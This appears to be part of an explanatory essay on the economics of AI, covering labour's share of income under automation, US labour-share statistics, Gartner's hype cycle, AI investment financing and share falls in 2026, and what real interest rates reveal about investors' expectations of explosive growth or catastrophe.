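Even if machines could do everything, people might still want some things from other people. Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, gave this reply to Trammell and Patel. Trammell later took it up himself in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026). He begins by showing how strong the reply can be. He imagines a consumer whose satisfaction is

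10 × (1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

where K is the amount of machine-made goods and L the amount of human-made goods, such as live concerts. Machine-made goods can give this person up to 10 points of satisfaction and human-made goods no more than 1.

Suppose everybody has one unit of human-made goods. Prices settle so that these goods take 9% of spending if everybody also has one unit of machine-made goods, 52% if they have five, and 99% if they have ten. The share rises because machine-made goods become so plentiful that another one is worth almost nothing, while human-made goods such as concerts stay scarce. A mild preference for human work could therefore leave workers with nearly all income even when machines make most goods.

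Trammell still expects labour's share to fall towards zero, for several reasons:

- Other things will stay scarce too. Mining already accounts for 1.2% of American GDP, compared with 1.1% for arts, entertainment and recreation, whose wage bill is below 0.6%.
- People buy some goods to beat a rival. Two armies or two sides in a lawsuit may go on buying more machines however many they already have.
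- Some wishes have no obvious limit, such as a longer life or doing more good through charity.
- Enjoying human work takes time. An evening at a concert costs more as machine-made entertainment gets better, and some passengers already prefer a driverless taxi to one with a driver.

The argument about time is persuasive for entertainment but weaker for the care of children, the sick and the old, which provides many more jobs than concerts do. A parent gives up no extra time by choosing a human childminder over a robot, because somebody has to look after the child anyway. The choice would then depend on how parents and patients weigh human company against a machine that might be safer and cheaper, and nobody has yet observed what they choose.

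A high labour share would not necessarily help most workers. A singer can perform for millions of people at once, so a few stars could earn most of what people spend on human work. Trammell notes that labour's share could then stay well above zero while typical wages fell relative to GDP.

### Property and taxes

The prediction that today's owners and their heirs will end up with nearly everything depends on their property staying secure for generations. Trammell and Patel accept that large wars have wiped out fortunes, but they think AI could make the world more stable and prevent such shocks.

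Courts, police forces and elected governments protect property, and all of them would come under strain in a country where a few owners received almost all income. Voters with no wages to lose might support seizing the machines. Whoever controlled the most capable AI systems might take other owners' property by force, concentrating ownership further. In either case, wealth at the time of full automation would be a poor guide to wealth a century later. This weakens the prediction about who will own everything, but not the prediction that wages will be a small part of income.

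Albrecht objects to the call for a worldwide capital tax, arguing that workers would pay much of it as long as production still needs them. Suppose savers insist on earning 4% after tax. If governments take 20% of the return, investments have to earn 5% before tax. Firms drop projects that would earn between 4% and 5%, so workers have less equipment and their wages fall. Owners could still save less even if an international agreement kept them from moving their capital abroad.

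Albrecht's point concerns the decades before full automation, while Trammell and Patel's tax is for the world after it, when wages would have little further to fall. Taxes on consumption or land might also work. Luduvice and Pinheiro simulated a separate tax on income from AI capital, which raised little money while AI was a small part of the capital stock. After the price of AI had halved, the revenue-maximizing tax paid for transfers that made low-skilled workers better off, at a small cost to skilled workers and entrepreneurs.

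### What the American figures measure

Labour's share in the United States is at its lowest level on record, but the published figures count different things.

| Measure | What it covers | Third quarter of 2026 | Earlier level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour share, nonfarm business | Pay and benefits, including an estimate for the self-employed, as a share of the output of businesses outside farming | 52.7% | 62.4% on average in the 1980s |
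| Pay and benefits in gross domestic income | Employees only, as a share of income in the whole economy, including government | 49.6% | Half or more in every year since 1929 |

The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes the nonfarm business share, for which Scheid (2026) gives the 1980s average. The series begins in 1947 and covers businesses that produce about 76% of GDP. Main Street Independent (2026), in *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter*, gives the figure for the whole economy and reports that 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers receive less than half of national income. The whole-economy share is lower partly because it counts none of self-employed people's earnings as pay, and partly because national income includes the rental value of people's own homes, which takes almost no labour to produce.

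The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* (2026) gives the figure that most news reports used. Comparing it with the third-quarter figure of 52.7% understates the fall, because the government revised its data back to 2021 at the end of September. In November the bureau estimated the third-quarter share at 53.0% and called it the lowest ever, so the revised second-quarter share must be higher than that. On 8 December the bureau lowered the third-quarter figure to 52.7%.

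Figures for the year to the third quarter avoid this problem. If pay and output are adjusted for the same prices, labour's share equals real pay per hour divided by output per hour. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, output per hour rose 2.4% over the year, while real pay per hour, including benefits, rose 0.7%. Labour's share therefore fell by about 1.7%, or nearly one percentage point. Real pay still rose slightly, as in the lower rows of the σ table, although wages without benefits had fallen behind prices by November.

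The labour share also depends on how statisticians treat the self-employed. Suppose a self-employed plumber works 2,000 hours and earns $100,000. Part of that is pay for his work and part is a return on his van and tools, but nobody records the split. Statisticians usually value his work at the average hourly pay of employees. If that is $35, they count $70,000 as labour income and $30,000 as capital income. If the average rises to $40, another $10,000 of his income moves from capital to labour, even though his work has not changed.

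Labour's share also depends on whether depreciation is subtracted from output. Suppose a country produces $100, pays workers $60 and needs $15 to replace worn-out equipment. Labour receives 60% of gross output, but 71% of the $85 left after replacement. If firms switch to equipment that wears out faster, replacement might take $20 of the $100 and pay might fall to $57. Labour's gross share drops by three points, yet workers still receive 71% of what is left. Trammell and Patel cite the economist Matthew Rognlie, who found that, after allowing for depreciation and excluding housing, the amount of capital and its share of income had moved in opposite directions in twentieth-century Britain and France, contrary to Piketty's reading.

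AI makes this adjustment more important because chips lose value quickly. If American companies owned $1 trillion of AI chips that lost 30% of their value a year, replacing the lost value would cost about 1% of US GDP. Gross figures would include that amount in capital income, even though it would not make the owners richer.

### How much of the fall AI can explain

Most of the fall in labour's share of national income came long before generative AI. The share stayed between 60% and 65% after the Second World War and began to fall in 2001, according to a November speech by Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, reported in EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026). It was 63.9% in early 2000 (Crosby, *A new low for American workers*, 2026) and has mostly been between 54% and 57% since 2010 (Phillips, *U.S. workers' share of national income falls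 to a new low*, 2026). The share had already fallen by at least seven percentage points when ChatGPT appeared, and it has fallen by between one and four since. Barr says that changes in how statisticians assign income explain part of the long decline, but that a downward trend remains after adjusting for them.

More machines alone cannot explain the fall in labour's share either. If capital per worker doubled between 2000 and 2026, σ in the formula would have to be about 3 for that alone to lower labour's share from 63.9% to 52.7%. Nearly all estimates of σ are far lower. Something else must have changed, such as what machines can do, how much competition firms face or how well workers can bargain.

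Barr names these three as the explanations that research supports. GDN Online adds globalisation. The national total cannot separate them. Take a bakery that adds $100 of value and pays $60 of it in wages. Its labour share falls to about 55% if a rival closes and the bakery raises its prices by enough to add $110. It also falls to 55% if the staff lose their union and accept $55, or if a better oven does $5 worth of their work. The causes should leave different marks on individual industries:

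| Cause | When labour's share should fall | Where it should fall most |
|---|---|---|
| AI replaces work | After 2022, and faster since agents spread | Software, finance and professional services, above all in firms that hand whole tasks to AI |
| Firms gain market power | Whenever leading firms pull ahead | Industries where a few firms have won customers and raised prices |
| Workers lose bargaining power | Over decades | Industries that lost unions or moved work abroad |
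| Technology companies grow | During the AI investment boom | In the national total, even if no industry's own share changes |
| Statisticians count income differently | When accounting rules or equipment change | Industries with many owner-managers or short-lived equipment |

The growth of technology companies could easily look like AI replacing workers. Suppose ordinary firms make up 95% of an economy and pay workers 55% of what they produce, while technology companies make up the other 5% and pay workers 20%. Workers' share of national income is then about 53%. If technology companies grow to 8% of the economy, that share falls by about one point, even though no firm has replaced any workers. The American share fell by about the same amount in the past year.

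Several figures from 2026 fit this explanation. Slok found that profit margins have risen at the seven largest technology companies and stayed flat at the other large firms. If those firms had replaced many workers with AI and kept the savings, their margins should have risen too. Daco, the EY-Parthenon economist, told Roytburg that AI has so far mainly concentrated gains in fewer companies.

Companies outside finance made 18.7% more profit per unit of output over the year to the third quarter, while their labour costs per unit fell by 0.8%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. If labour costs were $60 and profit was $15 in every $100 of sales, the fall in labour costs would have added about 50 cents to profit, out of an increase of $2.80. Most of the increase must therefore have come from higher prices or lower non-labour costs, although labour costs per unit would have risen if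 output per hour had not grown by 5%. The oil-driven inflation that Roytburg mentions in the spring and summer may have contributed, because pay usually takes time to catch up when prices jump.

The return on capital also rose too early for AI to be the main cause. Phillips quotes JPMorgan economist Michael Feroli, who finds that the return is high by historical standards and moved to a higher level around the pandemic, when very few firms used generative AI.

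Firms' reports suggest that AI's direct effect is small. Executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues put the average gain in sales per employee at 0.29% over three years. If workers had received none of that gain, labour's share would have fallen from 54% to about 53.8%, a drop less than a fifth as large as the past year's decline. The survey ended in January 2026, before the rapid spread of agents, and it provides little information about the profits of companies that sell AI.

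A better test would compare industries that use AI heavily with those that hardly use it, before and after 2022. If AI is replacing workers, labour's share of income should have fallen several points further among the heavy users, and the gap should be widest where people hand tasks over to AI instead of working with it. The test should also follow the same firms over time, to separate the effect of replacing workers from the growth of companies that always had few employees. A gap of a few tenths of a point would be weak evidence, since the bureau lowered its third-quarter figure by 0.3 points within five weeks.

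## What a boom or a crash in AI investment would show

Share and bond prices might show whether AI is a break with economic history before statistics on output and income do, because prices depend on what investors expect, while the statistics describe the past. Some people treat the boom in AI shares as proof that the technology will transform the economy, and would treat a crash as proof that it was mostly hype. Others think a crash is a stage that every important technology goes through.

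### Gartner's hype cycle

The idea that disappointment is a normal stage owes much to the hype cycle, a curve that Jackie Fenn, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, introduced in 1995. It plots people's expectations of a technology against time. Gartner divides it into five phases:

1. **Innovation Trigger:** a breakthrough or product launch gets people talking.
2. **Peak of Inflated Expectations:** use grows, but there is more hype than proof.
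3. **Trough of Disillusionment:** early users report poor performance and low returns.
4. **Slope of Enlightenment:** users work out what the technology is good for.
5. **Plateau of Productivity:** the technology delivers proven benefits.

Generative AI first appeared on Gartner's hype cycle for emerging technologies in 2020, two years before ChatGPT, according to BigDATAwire's *GenAI Begins Journey Into Trough of Disillusionment* (2024). Gartner (2023) put it at the peak and expected transformational benefits in two to five years, or between August 2025 and August 2028. A year later, Gartner (2024) said it had passed the peak. BigDATAwire's *AI Hype Cycle* (2025) reports that it was in the trough by the summer of 2025 and that fewer than 30% of AI leaders thought their chief executives were satisfied with the results.

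In January 2026, Gartner (2026) said that AI would stay in the trough all year, so companies would mostly buy it from their existing software suppliers instead of starting ambitious projects of their own. None of the 30 technologies on Gartner's 2026 curve for generative AI had reached the plateau, Hwang reports for the news site Digital Today. Coding assistants and similar applications were already on the slope, and Gartner expects them to reach the plateau soon (*The 2026 Hype Cycle for GenAI*, 2026).

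AI agents are at the peak of the hype cycle. Gartner's *What the 2026 Hype Cycle for Agentic AI Reveals* reports that 17% of organisations have deployed them and more than 60% expect to within two years. But Gartner (2026) expects companies to cancel more than 40% of their agent projects by the end of 2027 because of cost, unclear value or poor control of risks. Since agents run on large language models, different parts of generative AI are now at the peak, in the trough and on the slope.

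The trough has not reduced spending. In the same January release, Gartner forecast world AI spending of $2.52 trillion in 2026, 44% more than the year before, and in May Gartner (2026) raised this to $2.59 trillion. More than half of the January total was for infrastructure, which technology companies build ahead of demand, so the disappointed companies are not the main spenders. The January forecast included only $26 billion for AI models for the whole year, but Anthropic alone took in $17 billion in the third quarter. Gartner may count some of Anthropic's sales as software, but it probably also underestimated how quickly customers would buy.

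### How many technologies follow the curve

The Economist's *Artificial intelligence is losing hype* (2024) followed technologies through decades of Gartner's hype cycle placements and found that six in ten of those that fell into the trough did not recover. This weakens the reassurance that people often take from the curve's rise after the trough. Perhaps a fifth of the technologies went from excitement to disappointment to wide use. Cloud computing, solar power and social media spread without any such collapse. The once-common expectation that every home would have a 3D printer has not returned.

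On these figures, a technology in the trough has about a 40% chance of recovering. The estimate is shaky because nobody measures expectations, and Gartner's analysts place each technology by judgement. Ethan Mollick of the University of Pennsylvania called the result "vibe-based data".

Gartner, for example, placed cloud AI services, which let companies rent AI tools over the internet, on the slope in 2023. In 2024 it moved them back into the trough because so many new generative AI services had joined the category and users were having trouble with capacity, reliability and cost, as THE Journal's *Cloud AI Slides to Rock Bottom in Gartner 'Hype Cycle'* (2024) reports. By 2025 Gartner had dropped them from the chart because it no longer thought them cutting-edge. Anyone testing the curve has to decide whether that counts as reaching the plateau, and enough such decisions could change the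 40% a great deal. The boundaries of a category matter too. On 20 August 2024 Gartner (2024) put generative AI in finance at the peak, and the next day it declared generative AI in general past the peak.

The Economist concluded from the exercise that AI was a case of "easy come, easy go". It noted that AI stocks had fallen 15% in a few weeks and that the proportion of American firms using AI had slipped from 5.4% to 4.8%. That proportion then doubled by late 2025 on the same survey question. The Nasdaq Composite, a stock index with many technology companies, is also far higher than in the summer of 2024, even after its recent losses. The 2024 dip was therefore a poor guide to the next two years, whichever theory of hype one held.

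### What the money is paying for

Nvidia, which makes most of the chips for AI, had revenue of $115.8 billion in its latest quarter, twice as much as a year earlier, and a profit of $65.3 billion. About 93% of the revenue came from data centres, according to Xinhua (2026), *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth*.

Nvidia's results show how much other companies are willing to invest in AI equipment, while the accounts of AI companies are a better guide to final demand. Fortune (2026) reports in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* that Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $17 billion a year later. Quarter-on-quarter growth slowed from 144% to 47%, and a small operating profit turned into an operating loss of $567 million. The company mainly blamed expensive short-term contracts for computing power.

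Anthropic's net loss was much larger, at $23.3 billion, but most of that was an accounting charge on convertible notes, which are loans that lenders can exchange for shares. When a company becomes more valuable, the shares it may have to hand over are worth more, and the increase can count as a loss in its accounts. Anthropic's spending commitments are more worrying. They total about $895 billion, mostly for computing and infrastructure, which equals 13 years of revenue at its current rate.

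Data centre owners need more than one such customer. Gartner (2026) calculates that they would have to earn $8.5 trillion in total through 2030 to cover announced spending and financing costs and make a 12% return. If spending continues at its current pace, more than $3.5 trillion of it could face write-downs by then. Spread over five years, $8.5 trillion is $1.7 trillion a year, about 25 times Anthropic's current annual rate of revenue. That is a lot for such a young industry to earn, although Anthropic grew twelvefold in the past year.

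It is still less than 2% of world output. An ordinary technology could earn that much, so the size of the boom is not evidence that investors expect a break with economic history.

Much of the money is borrowed. The largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026, according to Reuters (2026), *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*. In its Financial Stability Report that November, the Bank of England called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warned that this makes trouble in one place more likely to spread.

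In a circular deal, some of the money comes back to the company that spent it. If a chip maker invests $10 billion in an AI company, and the AI company spends it on chips, the chip maker reports $10 billion of sales although no outside customer has paid for anything. Such deals can make sense if customers arrive later, but if they don't, the chip maker loses both its sales and its investment. In May 2025, Quagliotto's *Welcome to the AI trough of disillusionment* reported that the cloud businesses of Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft were already getting most of their AI revenue from AI laboratories and start-ups, some of which the same companies had funded.

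### The share falls of autumn 2026

On 5 November the Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5% to 24,315, which left it about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web (2026), *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months...* Reuters (2026), in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year*, lists the worries behind the fall. Investors doubted the financing and the returns, and wondered whether the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow the building of data centres. Chip makers fared worse. The PHLX index of chip shares lost a quarter of its value over October and November, as 24/7 Wall St. (2026) reports in *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month...* After another drop on 4 December the Nasdaq stood at 24,187, according to Xinhua (2026), *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens...*

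Bad news about current sales did not cause the falls, since Nvidia reported its doubled revenue twelve days after the worst day. Investors also still bought some AI shares during the sell-off. Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time on 19 November and raised about $81 billion, the largest such sale on record according to the Associated Press (2026), *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*. The shares fell below their offer price within a week, but by 4 December they were about 45% above it.

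A loss of 12% is so far a modest one. Between March 2000 and October 2002 the same index lost 78%.

### Railways, dot-coms and home 3D printers

In the 1840s railway shares attracted investors including Charles Darwin and John Stuart Mill. Prices peaked in 1845 and fell by about two thirds over the next five years. But the companies used much of the money they had raised to build lines that connected Britain from end to end. The dot-com boom ended similarly. The Economist counts 135 large internet companies that failed after the crash of 2000, but telecoms firms had by then laid the fibre-optic cables that the later internet ran on.

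Anyone who judged either technology by its lowest share prices would have been badly wrong. America's productivity boom outlasted the dot-com crash by several years.

However, these two cases are a biased sample, because people remember the crashes that useful technologies survived. Makers of home 3D printers also had a boom and a bust, and no transformation followed. Railways and the internet changed daily life, but neither was a discontinuity like the Industrial Revolution, which also had a crash. British investors rushed into canal shares in the early 1790s, until a financial crisis in 1793 ended the mania.

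A crash in AI would also leave less behind. Rails and cables were still useful decades later, but if AI chips keep losing 27% of their value a year, they will be worth about a fifth of their original price after five years. The buildings and power connections would last much longer, but if a revival took ten years, companies would have to buy new computers.

### What a crash would be evidence of

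Share prices can collapse because investors paid too much, even if they were right about the technology. Suppose they expect an AI company to earn $100 billion a year in profit and value it at 20 times that, or $2 trillion. Then a rival offers a model that is nearly as good at a much lower price, and the expected profit halves. The company loses $1 trillion in value, while its customers get the same work done more cheaply and probably use AI more.

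Investors can also be wrong about timing. Suppose a company borrows $10 billion at 8% to build a data centre and must repay $2.5 billion a year for five years. It expects to earn $3 billion a year, but the customers come two years late, as Narayanan and Kapoor's account of slow reorganisation would suggest. The company misses its payments, and the lender sells the data centre for $5 billion. The crash ruins the builder, but the new owner can charge much less, which makes AI cheaper for everyone else.

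Financing problems can cause a crash even if the outlook for AI has not changed. If lenders become nervous and refuse to renew short-term loans, borrowers have to sell assets, which lowers prices and makes other lenders nervous. The more circular and opaque the financing, the harder it is for a lender to tell which borrowers are sound.

None of these crashes would show that AI cannot do a given kind of work, that firms will stop reorganising around it, or that machines cannot replace people in the end. To judge those questions, one would have to look at how much firms use AI as its price falls. If a crash came while models were still processing a growing amount of text and code for paying customers, investors had probably misjudged price, timing or debt. If firms bought less AI work even as it got cheaper, they had found it less useful than they hoped. That would be evidence against both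 a discontinuity in the near future and the more optimistic forecasts for AI as a normal technology.

A crash could also change the outcome. AI laboratories pay for their computing power largely with investors' money. If the money stopped, progress would slow, and an intelligence explosion that would otherwise have come around 2030 might come much later or not at all. Anyone who took the crash as proof that the forecasters had been wrong would be overlooking that it had helped make their forecasts fail.

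### What interest rates would show

Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish propose a better place to look than share prices. In *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates* (2024), they argue that the bond market would react to explosive growth and to a catastrophe in the same way. The steps are these:

1. People who expect to be much richer later have little reason to save now, and people who expect to die soon have even less.
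2. If many investors expected either outcome, they would therefore save less and borrow more.
3. When fewer people want to lend and more want to borrow, real interest rates (interest after subtracting inflation) go up.
4. Long-term real rates are not unusually high.
5. So investors do not, on the whole, expect explosive growth or catastrophe soon.

Share prices are harder to interpret. Explosive growth could raise profits but ruin most existing companies, and the higher interest rates would push share prices down.

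The textbook formula behind step 3 is

r = ρ + γ × g + δ

where r is the real interest rate, ρ is people's impatience, g is the expected growth of consumption per person, γ is how quickly extra spending loses its value as people get richer, and δ is the yearly chance of a catastrophe that kills everybody. If ρ is 1%, γ is 1, g is 2% and δ is zero, the rate is 3%. If people expected growth of 10% a year, it would be 11%. If they expected ordinary growth but a 5% yearly chance of extinction, it would be 8%.

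Few investors are certain of such a dramatic outcome, but even the possibility of one would raise interest rates. A bond that pays $100 in ten years is worth nothing to people who will be dead by then, and almost nothing to people who will be extremely rich. If investors think there is a 20% chance of one or the other, they will pay about 20% less for the bond. The next table shows the effect on bonds that would otherwise pay a real rate of 2%.

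| Chance of explosion or catastrophe before the bond matures | Ten-year bond | Thirty-year bond |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 5% | 2.5% | 2.2% |
| 20% | 4.3% | 2.8% |
| 50% | 9.3% | 4.4% |

From 2023 to 2025, ten-year US government bonds with protection against inflation paid between about 1% and 2.5%. If rates in late 2026 were as high as those in the bottom row, with consumer prices rising 3.7% a year, the government would have to pay about 13% on ordinary ten-year bonds, a rate last seen in the mid-1980s. Cloud companies could hardly have financed their data centres with hundreds of billions of dollars of new debt at such rates. It is therefore safe to say that bond investors do not share Kokotajlo's view that an intelligence explosion before 2029 is more likely than not, at least if they think it would quickly make people rich or kill them. Bond rates cannot show whether investors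 see a 5% chance, because nobody knows the normal rate to within half a point.

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish support the link with data from many countries showing that long-term real rates were higher where people expected faster growth. The reaction to AI has so far been the opposite. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi found that long-term American bond yields tended to fall around the major model releases of 2023 and 2024 and to stay lower for weeks.

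One objection is that few traders act on such beliefs. A trader who expects an explosion in 2032 can bet against long-term bonds, but loses money every year until others come to agree. If the catastrophe happens, nobody will be left to pay the trader. Pension funds and central banks also hold many of the bonds for reasons that have little to do with AI forecasts. The reply is that the trader would make a large profit once opinion shifted, even before the explosion. That is a reasonable reply if opinion shifts within a year or two, but a weak one if the belief might stay unpopular until the last moment.

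Step 2 is more doubtful, because it assumes that people who expect explosive growth expect to share in it. Someone who thinks AI will make their work worthless and nearly all income will go to the owners of capital has a strong reason to save more while they still earn a wage. Narayanan's remark in Seoul about getting rich first rests on the same reasoning. If enough workers thought this way, their saving would hold interest rates down even though they expected a discontinuity.

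Real rates could also rise simply because companies that borrow hundreds of billions of dollars for data centres compete with everyone else who wants a loan. The Minneapolis Fed found in 2026 that weaker housing investment was offsetting this, but that may not last. Carollo and colleagues find that the building boom has also raised the prices of memory chips and other inputs enough to lift headline inflation. Higher inflation raises nominal interest rates but is not evidence about growth, so the argument has to use real rates.

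If real interest rates did rise by two percentage points, household saving would help to identify the cause. If companies were borrowing more to build, the higher rates would encourage people to save more, whereas people who expected AI to make them rich or kill them would save less despite the higher rates.
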